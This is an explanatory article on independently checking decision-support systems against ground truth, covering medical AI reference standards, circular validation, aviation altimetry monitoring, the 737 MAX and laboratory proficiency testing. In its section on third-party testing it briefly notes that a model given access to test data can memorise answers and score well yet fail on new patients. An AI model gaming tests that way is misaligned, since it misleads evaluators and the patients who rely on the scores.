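# Checking AI decision-support systems against independent ground truth: what it requires and where it has been tried

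## What it means to check a decision tool from outside

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person or another system to act on the result. Hospitals use them to identify patients who need treatment, banks to decide whom to lend to, and armed forces to choose targets. Aircraft altimeters do a simpler version of the same job. Checking such a system against independent ground truth means comparing its outputs with evidence about the world that neither the system nor its makers produced.

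Developers test their own systems, often carefully, but that is not enough. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page on the independent review of space software, says that development teams cannot be completely objective about their own work. It notes that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Even an objective developer who tests a system against the same records it reads has no way to notice when those records are wrong.

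### One recommendation, stage by stage

The pipeline is everything that produces a system's output: input records, data feeds, model, rules, and the system's own logs. Evidence that has passed through any of these is inside evidence, and evidence that reaches the checker by another route is outside evidence.

ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant, is the worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). An examiner enters the patient's age and ultrasound findings, and the model estimates the probability of malignancy, say 14%. This is compared with a threshold, which clinicians often set at 10%. The advice is advanced surgery if the probability is at or above the threshold, and a more conservative operation if it is below. The surgeon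 then operates, and the hospital's software logs what happened.

| Stage | Inside evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input record | The stored values, and software checks that they are complete and in range | A second examiner's scan of the same patient on another machine |
| Model | The 14% itself, and the developer's own test results | How often tumours scored near 14% prove malignant, according to pathologists at other hospitals |
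| Threshold | The setting in the software | What clinicians and patients think a missed cancer costs, compared with needless surgery |
| Advice | The message as the software stored it | What the surgeon remembers reading |
| Action | The box the surgeon ticked to accept or reject the advice | The operating theatre's own record of the operation |
| Log | The software's account of all the above | The pathologist's report on the tissue removed |

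Unlike the other rows, the threshold can't be settled by a fact about the patient. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster's group acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. An outside check can count the needless operations, but deciding whether nine is too many requires judgement.

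A perfect log proves that the model computed 14% from the stored inputs, but it is not evidence of whether the tumour was malignant. Outside evidence can also become inside evidence, for example if the hospital copies the pathologist's report into the database that the developer uses to train the next version.

### The truth and the record of it

Ground truth is what was actually the case, whether or not anyone recorded it. A reference standard, such as a pathologist's report, is the best available record of the ground truth. Checkers have access only to this record, not to the ground truth itself.

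The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists "ground truth" and "reference standard" as synonyms in its digital health glossary. But Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, note that CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard" in 2024 because a label may itself be uncertain. ISO 5725, the international standard on measurement accuracy, makes a similar distinction between the "true value" and the "accepted reference value" that stands in for it. The reference value can be an established scientific value, a value certified by a national or international body, a consensus reached by a scientific group or, failing all of those, the average of a specified set of measurements. Poiron, Cabon and Cuggia (2024), in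 *How Trueness of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Machine Learning Is Assessed?*, sorted 77 studies of medical decision-support systems into these categories and found that 41.5% fitted none of them, including some in which a single expert had labelled everything.

The developer usually chooses the reference standard. For *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) spent 11 months watching managers at a health care organisation try out five AI tools. One tool, which sorted mammograms into likely cancer and likely benign, had made headlines by beating every radiologist in a test. The managers found that its developers had treated a radiologist panel's judgement as the right answer, and that the panel saw only one mammogram per patient, the same image the tool saw. Radiologists themselves check such a diagnosis against the pathology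 result and the patient's later health. The managers decided to build a different tool with better labels.

An external check compares a system's outputs with a reference source, which is the data, instrument or institution outside the pipeline that supplies a reference standard.

### The usual measures

Once there is a reference standard, comparing a tool's output with it is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the tool flags 170 patients, 80 who have the disease and 90 who don't.

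Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. This last figure depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a population where 10 in 1,000 are sick, the same tool flags 8 of them along with 99 healthy people, so its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89% in the first population, but a tool that never flagged anyone would score 90%.

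Those measures apply to yes-or-no classifications, while two others apply to the probabilities themselves. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX scored 0.91 on 894 women recruited after its development had ended. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but no woman would ever reach the 10% threshold. They therefore deny that any AUC is high enough to make a model useful in itself, since the AUC also ignores how serious each kind of mistake is.

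A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of 100 patients given a 20% risk of breast cancer, about 20 have it. Checking calibration would therefore reveal if every predicted risk had been divided by 100. The crudest check divides the number of cases observed by the number the model predicted. A result of 1 means the predicted risks are right on average, though some may be too high and others too low.

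A tool's measured accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti of the FDA imagine two phone apps that use the same algorithm to diagnose skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as too poor to read. The stricter app looks more accurate because some of the photographs it rejects are readable but hard to diagnose. They suggest recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as a mistake.

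### A circular check

All of these measures are distorted when the system and the reference standard share a source. In an invented example, a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions using a shared database, and a tester marks the answers against the same database, which is wrong in 50 of the cases. The tool is right in 910 of the 950 cases where the database is correct, and in the other 50 its answer matches the wrong record 48 times. The tester would score the tool at 95.8% accuracy, but its true accuracy is 91.2%.

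| | Cases | Answers that match the database | Answers that match the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound records | 950 | 910 | 910 |
| Wrong records | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 958 (95.8%) | 912 (91.2%) |

The tester counts 42 errors, but two of those are correct answers that the database marks as wrong, and the true number of errors is 88. The tester misses 48 errors, more than half of the total, and can't find them using the database alone because the tool and the database agree on them. Rechecking the 42 disagreements more carefully finds none of these errors, and a larger test on the same database only estimates the wrong number more precisely. Checking a random sample of cases against outside evidence can reveal such errors. In 100 cases, it would reveal about nine errors where the database shows about four, and the tool and the database would agree in roughly five of the nine.

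Now suppose a rival tool never reads the database. It is also right on 910 of the 950 correctly recorded cases, and it gets 48 of the 50 badly recorded ones right. It scores 91.2% against the database and 95.8% against the true answers. The first tool's scores were the reverse, so a tester who had only the database would choose the worse tool.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a closely related problem in medicine called incorporation bias, which arises when the test being examined forms part of the reference standard. In their example, a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked brain shunts used the surgeons' decision to operate as its reference, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish this from cases where the tool and the reference draw on the same data and so fail on the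 same patients, as in the database example. Hiding the tool's answer from the person who sets the reference prevents incorporation bias, but it doesn't fix the problem of shared data.

Alkhattab and Bokhary found that 33 of 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth judged the AI against a human reading of the same image, so the AI and its reference shared a source. In one more study, they could not determine what the reference was. In a separate study of human cadaver jaws, people reading single digital X-rays detected only 27% of the cases confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that a model with a reported sensitivity of 90% against such readers would detect about 26% of the disease if it simply reproduced their labels. This is a hypothetical case, and a real model might detect some of the disease the readers miss or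 might miss everything they do.

Studies have tested one commercial product family against both kinds of reference. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when the reference was two people reading the same X-rays. It was 47.9% when the reference was three-dimensional scans, which two specialists read without knowing the product's answers. Clinicians working from the X-rays reached 65.3% against the same scans. The first study covered only 60 teeth, and the two studies differed in patients and design, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the reference. Still, the gap is very large to attribute to the other differences alone.

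### Internal testing and external validation

A test can also overstate a system's performance if its cases are too similar to the ones the system learned from. In medical statistics, internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its training data, for instance by holding back a random fifth of the records, while external validation uses patients from another place or time.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why internal results tend to be too high. The training data have shaped the model in many ways, including the choice between rival versions, so they contain little that is new to the model. Patients elsewhere also vary in ways that one hospital's records do not show. Chen and colleagues want test data that come from several sites and that developers have not seen. They also want developers to freeze the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks these data.

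Few researchers validate their models externally. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for 2010 to 2023 and found external validation in 3.7% of the papers on machine learning. The figure is rough because they searched titles, abstracts and keywords, which will miss some papers and wrongly include others. The practice is spreading, since 232 of the 239 papers they counted with external validation came from the last five years of the period.

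The word "validation" is also ambiguous. Machine-learning engineers often use it for tuning a model before any real test. The FDA avoids that usage because its regulations give the word a specific meaning. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, calls validation internal when the developer does it and external when an independent party does. So a buyer who reads "externally validated" may learn which patients were in the test or who ran it, but not where the correct answers came from. If a new hospital tested the mammography tool on its own patients and treated its radiologists' readings of the same single images as correct, that would be an external validation but not an external check. Conversely, biopsy results for patients at the hospital where the developers trained the tool could provide an external check without external validation.

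### Three requirements

A reference source has to meet three requirements before a comparison with it means much.

The first is freshness, meaning how recently someone confirmed a record relative to how fast the thing it describes changes. Data managers call this "currentness" or timeliness, and Dataversity, a trade publisher, defines it as data being "of the right age" for a specific use. For example, Pavlou and colleagues accept a gap of a few days between a scan and its reference test for a chronic disease, but not for an acute one, because the patient may have recovered or got worse in the meantime.

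Provenance is the documented origin of a record and of everything done to it since. To verify it, a checker needs to name the person or instrument that first produced the record and list every later change. In 19.5% of the studies that Poiron and colleagues examined, the text did not directly explain how the researchers had arrived at the right answers, so a reader could not apply this test. STARD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic AI, now covers both the origin of the data and the labelling procedure, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. Checking provenance would have exposed the circular check above by tracing the tool's inputs and the tester's answers to the same database.

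Independence is both organisational and technical. A checker is organisationally independent if the party it examines neither controls nor pays it. The test is whether that party could stop the check, edit it or deprive it of resources. NASA splits this into managerial independence, where reviewers choose what to examine and report without the developers' approval, and financial independence, where someone other than the developers controls the budget. A checker is technically independent if it shares no data, model or tools with the system. The test is whether the checker's data would be wrong whenever the system's data were, so that both would fail together (a common-cause failure). NASA uses "technical independence" more narrowly, to mean that reviewers took no part in development.

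A checker can be independent of the developer without using independent evidence, or the reverse. An auditor with no ties to the firm who marks the 1,000 answers against the shared database will report a score of 95.8% in good faith. An employee of the developer who collects outside evidence can find the 48 hidden errors, but their manager may not want to publish them.

People who accept all this still disagree about who should do the checking, and how often. The argument for separate instruments that measure the same quantity as the system in a different way comes from aviation. Medical laboratories and imaging are the precedent for having a third party test every product on its own set of cases with known answers. Many who study hospital prediction models want each site to test the model itself and keep testing it because, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues,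 nobody can definitively call a model externally valid. In credit scoring and banking, the precedent is a team inside the firm that did not build the model and has the authority to challenge it. Opponents of compulsory outside checks respond that such checks can cost more than the errors they catch.

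## The case for separate measuring instruments: aviation

Some engineers hold that when lives depend on a system's reading, someone should measure the same quantity with equipment the system does not control. Their best precedent is height monitoring, the routine measurement of the actual heights at which aircraft fly. Aviation authorities introduced it when they cut the vertical gap between aircraft at cruising altitude from 2,000 feet to 1,000.

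An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to feet with a standard formula. At cruising altitude all pilots set their altimeters to the same reference pressure, 29.92 inches of mercury, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines a "flight level" as a surface of constant pressure. Flight level 350, or FL350, is the surface where the pressure is what the formula assigns to 35,000 feet. The surface rises and falls with the weather, and according to *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), pressure altitude can differ from satellite-measured height by hundreds of metres. This difference does no harm as long as all the aircraft in an area rise and fall together, but an aircraft that measures the pressure wrongly is a danger.

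### An error that nobody on board can see

In 1960 ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, set the vertical gap between aircraft above FL290 (about 29,000 feet) at 2,000 feet because altimeters lose accuracy in thin air. According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), the choice of FL290 was based more on how high aircraft of the time could fly than on measurement. The rule became expensive when fuel prices rose in the 1970s. According to PARMO's *Safety Seminar* (2026), a presentation by the agency that monitors Pacific airspace, an aircraft burns about 1% more fuel for every 1,000 feet it flies below its best altitude.

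After six years of national studies, an ICAO panel concluded in 1988 that a 1,000-foot gap was feasible, provided that aircraft met a new performance specification, crews followed new procedures and someone monitored the results. The North Atlantic adopted the smaller gap in 1997, Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005. Now called the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), it applies between FL290 and FL410 almost everywhere. Most of the large oceanic airlines recovered the cost of the new equipment within a year from fuel savings alone, which gave them a good reason to accept the monitoring.

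If a controller assigns FL350 and the altimeter shows 34,700 feet, both the crew and the controller can see the 300-foot deviation. Neither can see an altimetry system error, which is the difference between the level the altimeter shows and the pressure level at which the aircraft is actually flying. With such an error, the autopilot holds the altimeter reading at 35,000 feet while the aircraft flies at a different level, and the transponder sends the same wrong figure to controllers and to the collision-avoidance equipment on other aircraft.

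The FAA's *Altimetry System Error (ASE) Data Collection and Performance Monitoring* gives the example of an aircraft flying at FL344 while every display, on board and on the ground, shows FL350. An aircraft flying correctly at FL340 would be 400 feet below it, not the 1,000 feet displayed.

RVSM aircraft carry two altimetry systems, and ICAO tells crews to compare them every hour and report a fault if they differ by more than 200 feet. This check catches a gross failure of one system but not an error that both share, such as when a new fitting on the fuselage disturbs the air around both sets of sensors. The tolerance is also wide. SKYbrary's *Altimetry System Error* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety library, reports that differences of more than 100 feet between the pilot's and co-pilot's systems have not been uncommon.

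### Measuring one aircraft

To find the error, a monitoring agency needs the aircraft's height and the height of the pressure surface the aircraft is supposed to be flying at, both from sources other than the altimeter.

ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2019) describes three ways to obtain the aircraft's height. A ground station with five receivers can work out the position of an aircraft within a radius of 30 to 50 nautical miles by comparing when the transponder's signal reaches each receiver. A technician can carry a portable satellite-positioning unit on board for one flight. Or the agency can use the satellite-derived height that many aircraft now broadcast about once a second through a system called ADS-B.

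The height of the pressure surface comes from weather models. Falk (2025), in *Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Height Monitoring*, explains how the FAA does the calculation:

1. The software downloads weather data and converts the height of each pressure surface to the same baseline that satellite positioning uses, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's shape.
2. It cuts the aircraft's track into two-minute segments, keeps those in which the aircraft was flying level, joins them up and divides the result into five-minute samples.
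3. For each second of a sample, it estimates the height of the pressure surface at that time and place and compares it with the satellite height.
4. It averages the differences over the five minutes. Aircraft broadcast their height rounded to the nearest 25 feet, and averaging removes most of the resulting noise.
5. It discards samples with fewer than 60 readings out of the expected 300, with poor satellite data, or with a standard deviation above 30 feet.

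The following example uses an invented aircraft. Falk gives the subtraction in both orders, and the example uses the one in which a negative result means the aircraft is too low.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Level shown in the cockpit and to controllers | The aircraft's pressure sensors | FL350 |
| Height of the aircraft | Satellite positioning | 35,280 ft |
| Height of the FL350 surface at that time and place | Weather model | 35,600 ft |
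| Altimetry system error | 35,280 minus 35,600 | −320 ft |

This aircraft is 320 feet lower than its crew and controllers think, and another aircraft flying correctly at FL340 has only about 680 feet of clearance beneath it. Comparing the satellite height of 35,280 feet directly with the altimeter reading of 35,000 feet would have wrongly suggested that the aircraft was 280 feet too high. The weather data are therefore as much a part of the reference standard as the satellites are.

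They are also its weaker part. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency writes in *Statistical Analysis of Altimetry System Error (ASE) Variation* (2023) that "there is no truth data" for the error. The agency searched seven years of data on 2,525 aircraft with stable errors, almost 94 million one-minute readings, for patterns that no single aircraft could explain. The measured error shifted by up to about 30 feet with the time of day and about 20 feet with the date, most likely because of the weather model. The shifts were smallest near the hours for which the model supplies data. In an extreme case they could reach 70 feet, which would still leave the invented aircraft with an error of at least 250 feet. An aircraft with a measured error of 130 feet after a single hour of data is harder to judge, and the agency might want to measure it again.

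Independence helps in two ways. Falk points out that satellite and weather data come from separate sources, so their errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 30 and 40 feet would combine to 50 feet, not 70. Independence also helps FAA analysts find bad measurements. A fault in the weather data shifts the results of every aircraft in the area, while a fault in an altimeter affects only one aircraft, wherever it flies, so the analysts compare different aircraft at the same time or in the same area. In one case that Falk shows, an aircraft's apparent error changed by 180 feet in 25 minutes. An altimeter's error rarely changes that fast, but storms and air flowing over mountains can both make the weather model inaccurate.

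### How much error is too much

ICAO sets three limits. The average error of all aircraft built to the same design must be less than 80 feet. That average plus three standard deviations must be less than 245 feet, and so must the error of any individual aircraft. A design whose aircraft average 50 feet of error with a standard deviation of 60 feet would meet the second limit, at 230 feet, but with a standard deviation of 70 feet it would exceed it, at 260. The FAA puts an aircraft on a watch list when its error reaches 200 feet.

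Certification limits are slightly different. For older designs, US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile limit the average error to 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations to 200 feet, at the speeds and weights at which the aircraft usually flies. Across the full range of speeds and weights, the limits are 120 and 245 feet.

These limits derive from a target level of safety. ICAO accepts no more than 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from errors in height-keeping equipment, and it cites a target of 5 per billion for loss of vertical separation from any cause. One collision counts as two accidents. These targets are too low to test by counting crashes. Aircraft flew about 1.35 million hours at these levels around Australia and its neighbours in 2025, and with that much flying each year, the overall target allows one fatal accident roughly every 150 years.

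The agencies use measured errors instead. ICAO requires that the chance of two aircraft losing their planned 1,000 feet entirely be no more than 1.7 in 100 million. It then assumes that an aircraft passes 2.5 others per hour coming the other way on its route, with a 0.058 chance each time that the two are also lined up sideways. Multiplying the three gives

2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

which is the target for equipment. The middle figure assumes that aircraft typically stray about 0.3 nautical miles from the centre of their route. As navigation gets more accurate they stray less and line up more often, so the same altimeter error becomes more dangerous.

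Recent estimates are well within the targets. AAMA's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the risk from equipment was 0.10 per billion hours and the total risk was 2.24. An assessment published by ICAO gives corresponding figures of 0.35 and 3.21 for Japanese airspace.

Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from people, for instance when one control centre hands an aircraft to the next at a different level from the one it announced. Even the airspace with the best independent measurement of altimeters relies on self-reporting to estimate this larger risk. AAMA's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains that the agencies calculate it from reports of such errors that air traffic services submit, not from height monitoring. The Australian agency counted 123 of these deviations in 2025, up from 71 the year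 before. The rise could come from more errors or from more honest reporting.

### The assumption that monitoring overturned

When RVSM began, experts believed that an aircraft's altimetry error would stay the same for life after certification, and that routine maintenance would find any large error. Both beliefs were untested because nobody could measure whole fleets in flight.

The European ground stations, built to support the change, gradually collected records on hundreds of aircraft. According to SKYbrary, the errors of some aircraft were drifting steadily, and sometimes the drift affected a whole aircraft type. One aircraft's error grew from about 50 feet to more than 150 in a year, until the European monitoring agency noticed and the operator replaced faulty pressure probes. Between 2008 and 2010 the agency investigated 157 individual aircraft and 12 types. The causes were mostly mundane,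 such as leaking pipes, damaged sensors and poor paintwork near the openings where the aircraft samples the air. Hospital prediction models also drift, though for other reasons.

ICAO responded by making monitoring permanent. It later required every operator to take part, starting in 2007 according to PARMO or 2010 according to SKYbrary. The monitoring agencies adopted the current schedule in June 2026. It appears in *Outcomes of RASMAG-MAWG and RMACG Meetings* (2026), a paper by MAAR, the monitoring agency for much of Asia.

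| Aircraft design | Share of an operator's aircraft to measure | Out of 50 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Common design with data showing that it complies | At least 2 | 2 |
| Common design with too little data | At least 60% | 30 |
| One-off or modified design with no common approval | All | 50 |

The operator must repeat this every two years or every 1,000 flight hours, whichever is longer. The 2026 version changed little. It added a new Gulfstream business jet to the 60% group and four military types to the group in which operators must measure every aircraft.

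Because the deadline is whichever interval is longer, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year is due for measurement after two years, but a private jet that flies 200 hours a year can go five years between measurements. MAAR reports that business and private aircraft make up a growing share of the large errors, so the minimum schedule is loosest for some of the aircraft that most need checking. This matters less in US airspace, because the FAA says on its *NAARMO RVSM Monitoring Methods* page that it will measure suitably equipped aircraft every day they fly at these levels.

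### What the measurements have found

US monitors have opened 278 reports of large errors since March 2016, according to figures that PARMO presented in June 2026. They had closed 251 of them, and 27 were still open. The FAA counted 22,135 US aircraft in the RVSM programme in 2016, so this is very roughly one aircraft in 80 over ten years. PARMO's recent examples are mostly business jets:

| Found | Size of error | What mechanics found or did |
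|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 600 ft | A disconnected pressure line to the co-pilot's air data computer |
| September 2025 | 900 ft or more | Failed rubber hoses |
| October 2025 | 900 ft or more | A leak in the pressure system |
| December 2025 | 400 ft | Replaced one probe, then two more when the error persisted |
| May 2026 | 301 ft | Water in the pressure lines |

An aircraft with a 900-foot error is almost at the next flight level, where other traffic may be. Its operator fixed the September fault within five days of the report and the October one within three. The December case took longer because the first repair only partly worked. The monitors found this by continuing to measure the aircraft after the repair. Under the FAA procedure, the monitoring agency measures a repaired aircraft again in flight before reporting the problem solved.

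MAAR's *ASE Case Studies Highlighting the Importance of Compliance with the LTHM Requirement* (2025) describes an older case in which an aircraft passed its calibration checks on the ground, but US stations then measured errors of 338, 206 and 218 feet in different regions. Worn probes, a deformed structure and changes to the surface near the sensors contributed to the errors, as did conditions that a ground test doesn't reproduce, such as air loads and temperature. This is the strongest of the cases for separate instruments because the aircraft had passed the operator's tests, so a more careful reading of the maintenance log would not have revealed the errors.

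In another of MAAR's cases, a business jet crossing Europe happened to pass over a ground station, which recorded a 500-foot error. Someone had attached an external component to the fuselage without checking how it affected the altimeters. A third aircraft had a 900-foot error because a switch had been left in the wrong position, probably after maintenance.

This is good evidence that separate instruments find faults that crews, controllers and mechanics miss. It is weaker evidence of how many collisions the instruments prevent, because that number comes from a model and even a large error causes a collision only if another aircraft is in the way.

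### How separate the instruments are

The American system for checking altimeters has become less independent as it has improved. The FAA has retired its ground stations and planned to end support by August 2025 for its portable units, which had monitored more than 21,000 flights in 30 years. It now relies on the satellite-derived height that each aircraft broadcasts. This reference still fails for different reasons from the altimeter, because satellite positioning doesn't use air pressure, but the receiver and transmitter are part of the aircraft being tested.

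Broadcasts let the FAA compare thousands of aircraft every day, whereas a portable unit measured one flight at a time, at considerable cost to the operator. More measurements also average out weather errors, so each result is more reliable. This seems a good trade as long as satellite positioning works, but MAAR reports that jamming and false satellite signals are increasing and affect height monitoring. They can disrupt navigation at the same time, so they are a possible common cause of failure in both. A ground station that times transponder signals measures height without relying on the aircraft's satellite receiver.

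The newer method also requires the aircraft to keep broadcasting. In May 2024 US monitors noticed a jet with a 350-foot error, and they issued a report that October. The jet was not on Mexico's list of approved aircraft, and the monitors tried to coordinate with the Mexican authorities. In June 2026 the case was still open and the jet was no longer transmitting its position.

That case also shows the limits of the monitors' authority. ICAO makes them responsible for measuring and reporting, and leaves it to governments to ground an aircraft or withdraw its approval. If a government does nothing, the monitors can propose adding it to a regional list of deficiencies. An FAA branch runs the monitoring agencies for North America and the Pacific, and the FAA also regulates US airlines and controls US air traffic. These agencies are independent of the airlines and manufacturers whose altimeters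 they check, but not of the regulator that approved those altimeters.

### Beacons, simulators and crash recorders

Other parts of aviation use the same principle, with different degrees of independence.

Instrument landing systems guide aircraft to a runway with radio beams. Monitors on the ground shut a transmitter down if its signal goes out of tolerance, but authorities also send specially equipped aircraft to fly the approach. These aircraft compare the beam as a pilot would receive it with their own position from a separate source, such as corrected satellite data. The flights catch problems that a monitor next to the transmitter can miss, such as a new building that reflects the signal. Although the instruments are separate, in the United States the same organisation, the FAA, runs both the inspection flights and most of the transmitters.

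Pilots train for emergencies in simulators, and regulators approve a simulator only after comparing it with recordings from test flights of the real aircraft. In a normal climb, for example, US rules allow the simulator's airspeed to differ from the recording by up to 3 knots. Operators must repeat the tests regularly. This check is limited because the recordings usually come from the aircraft's manufacturer and cover only the manoeuvres its test pilots flew. In 2019 Boeing acknowledged that it had needed to correct the software of simulators for its 737 MAX, which had not reproduced some flight conditions properly.

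ICAO requires the authority that investigates crashes to be independent of the aviation regulator. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. The separation matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. But a flight recorder stores what the aircraft's own sensors reported, so investigators have to compare its data with radar tracks, wreckage and maintenance records to find out whether the sensors were right.

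### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test of the case for separate instruments, because they would have fixed only part of the problem. The aircraft failed for lack of both technical and organisational independence.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic trim function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. Two vanes, one on each side of the nose, measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the vane MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a replacement vane that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, one vane read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people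 in total.

The flight recorders had stored readings from both vanes each time, so evidence of the fault was on board. Boeing's redesigned software compares the two readings and keeps MCAS off when they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This supports the claim that a system with power over an aircraft should not act on a single unchecked reading. Comparing two vanes is a weaker safeguard than height monitoring, though, because vanes of the same design can freeze or break in the same way, just as separately written programs can share mistakes.

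Height monitoring would not have saved either flight. Its results arrive hours or days later, which is soon enough to catch an altimeter that drifts over months but not a vane that fails during take-off. Where a fault can kill people within minutes, the separate instrument has to be on board and connected to the system, so it is no longer fully outside the pipeline.

The certification process had a similar weakness. The FAA has long delegated much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, partly because they know the aircraft best and the FAA lacks the staff to do it all. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. A better sensor would not have fixed the FAA's lack of knowledge or corrected Boeing's assumption that pilots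 would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. Testing that assumption would have required timing ordinary crews in a realistic simulator, with the alarms that a failed vane sets off.

### Rules for machine-learned systems

Aviation regulators are now working out what to ask of software that learns from data, such as a camera system that finds the runway. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued the second version of its machine learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. They must also test the trained model on data not used in its training. EASA also asks for a later review of how developers handled the data and the training, which it calls independent data and learning verification.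 In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal based on this work, with comments due by February 2026.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and imposes no requirements. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from systems that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. SAE International and EUROCAE joined in 2019 to write a shared standard for developing and approving AI systems, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Regulators often accept these two bodies' standards as a way of meeting their rules.

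Separate test data and independent verification are useful, but neither is a separate measuring instrument. Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, verification is independent if someone other than the item's developer does it, even someone at the same company. Test data can also contain the same mistakes as the training data. If haze hides the far end of a runway in some photographs, labelers may mark the runway too short in both sets, and a model that copies their mistake will pass. Comparing the model's output with a ground survey of the runway and the aircraft's separately measured position would expose the error.

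## The case for testing every product on cases held by a third party: medical laboratories and imaging

A monitoring agency can check an altimeter in flight by measuring the aircraft's height another way at the same moment. Few medical results can be checked immediately. It may take days to learn which bacterium is in a sample, and years to learn whether a mammogram showed an early cancer. A third party can instead collect cases whose answers are already known, keep the answers secret, and give the same cases to everyone who performs or sells the test.

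Supporters of third-party testing believe that a product's maker should never hold the test cases. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, ran a group on health AI jointly with the World Health Organization. In ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), the group writes that test data "must be unpublished and be withheld from the AI developer". Otherwise a model can memorise the answers, score very well and then fail on new patients. It adds that developers' own tests are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own data and methods.

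### Unknown samples in the post

Medical laboratories have worked this way for decades, through what is called proficiency testing. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) traces the American system to 1946, when volunteer laboratories in three states ran blood tests on the same 12 samples. Their results differed so much that the College of American Pathologists set up the first voluntary programme. Testing became compulsory for some laboratories in the 1960s and for many more under a 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments.

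The current US rules appear in *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR). A programme for bacteria must send each laboratory at least five samples, at least three times a year. The same numbers apply to fungi, parasites and viruses, while tuberculosis and related bacteria need only two rounds a year. At least a quarter of the bacterial samples must mix the harmful organism with others that normally live in the body, as real specimens often do.

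The laboratory has to treat these samples like any patient's. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the staff who normally do the test to run the samples alongside their regular work, with the usual method and the usual number of repeats. The analyst and the laboratory director must both sign a statement that this was done. The rule was a response to how laboratories had handled test samples in the past. Peterson and colleagues describe reports from before the 1988 law of laboratories that ran each sample several times and submitted the average, gave all the samples to their best analyst, or compared answers with other laboratories before submitting them.

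Laboratories may not discuss results with each other until the deadline has passed. They also may not send a sample to another laboratory for a test they are certified to do themselves, because the score would then measure the other laboratory's work. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the rules, can revoke the certificate of a laboratory that intentionally passes on a sample for at least a year. Revocation was automatic until Congress made it discretionary in a 2012 law, which the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) cites.

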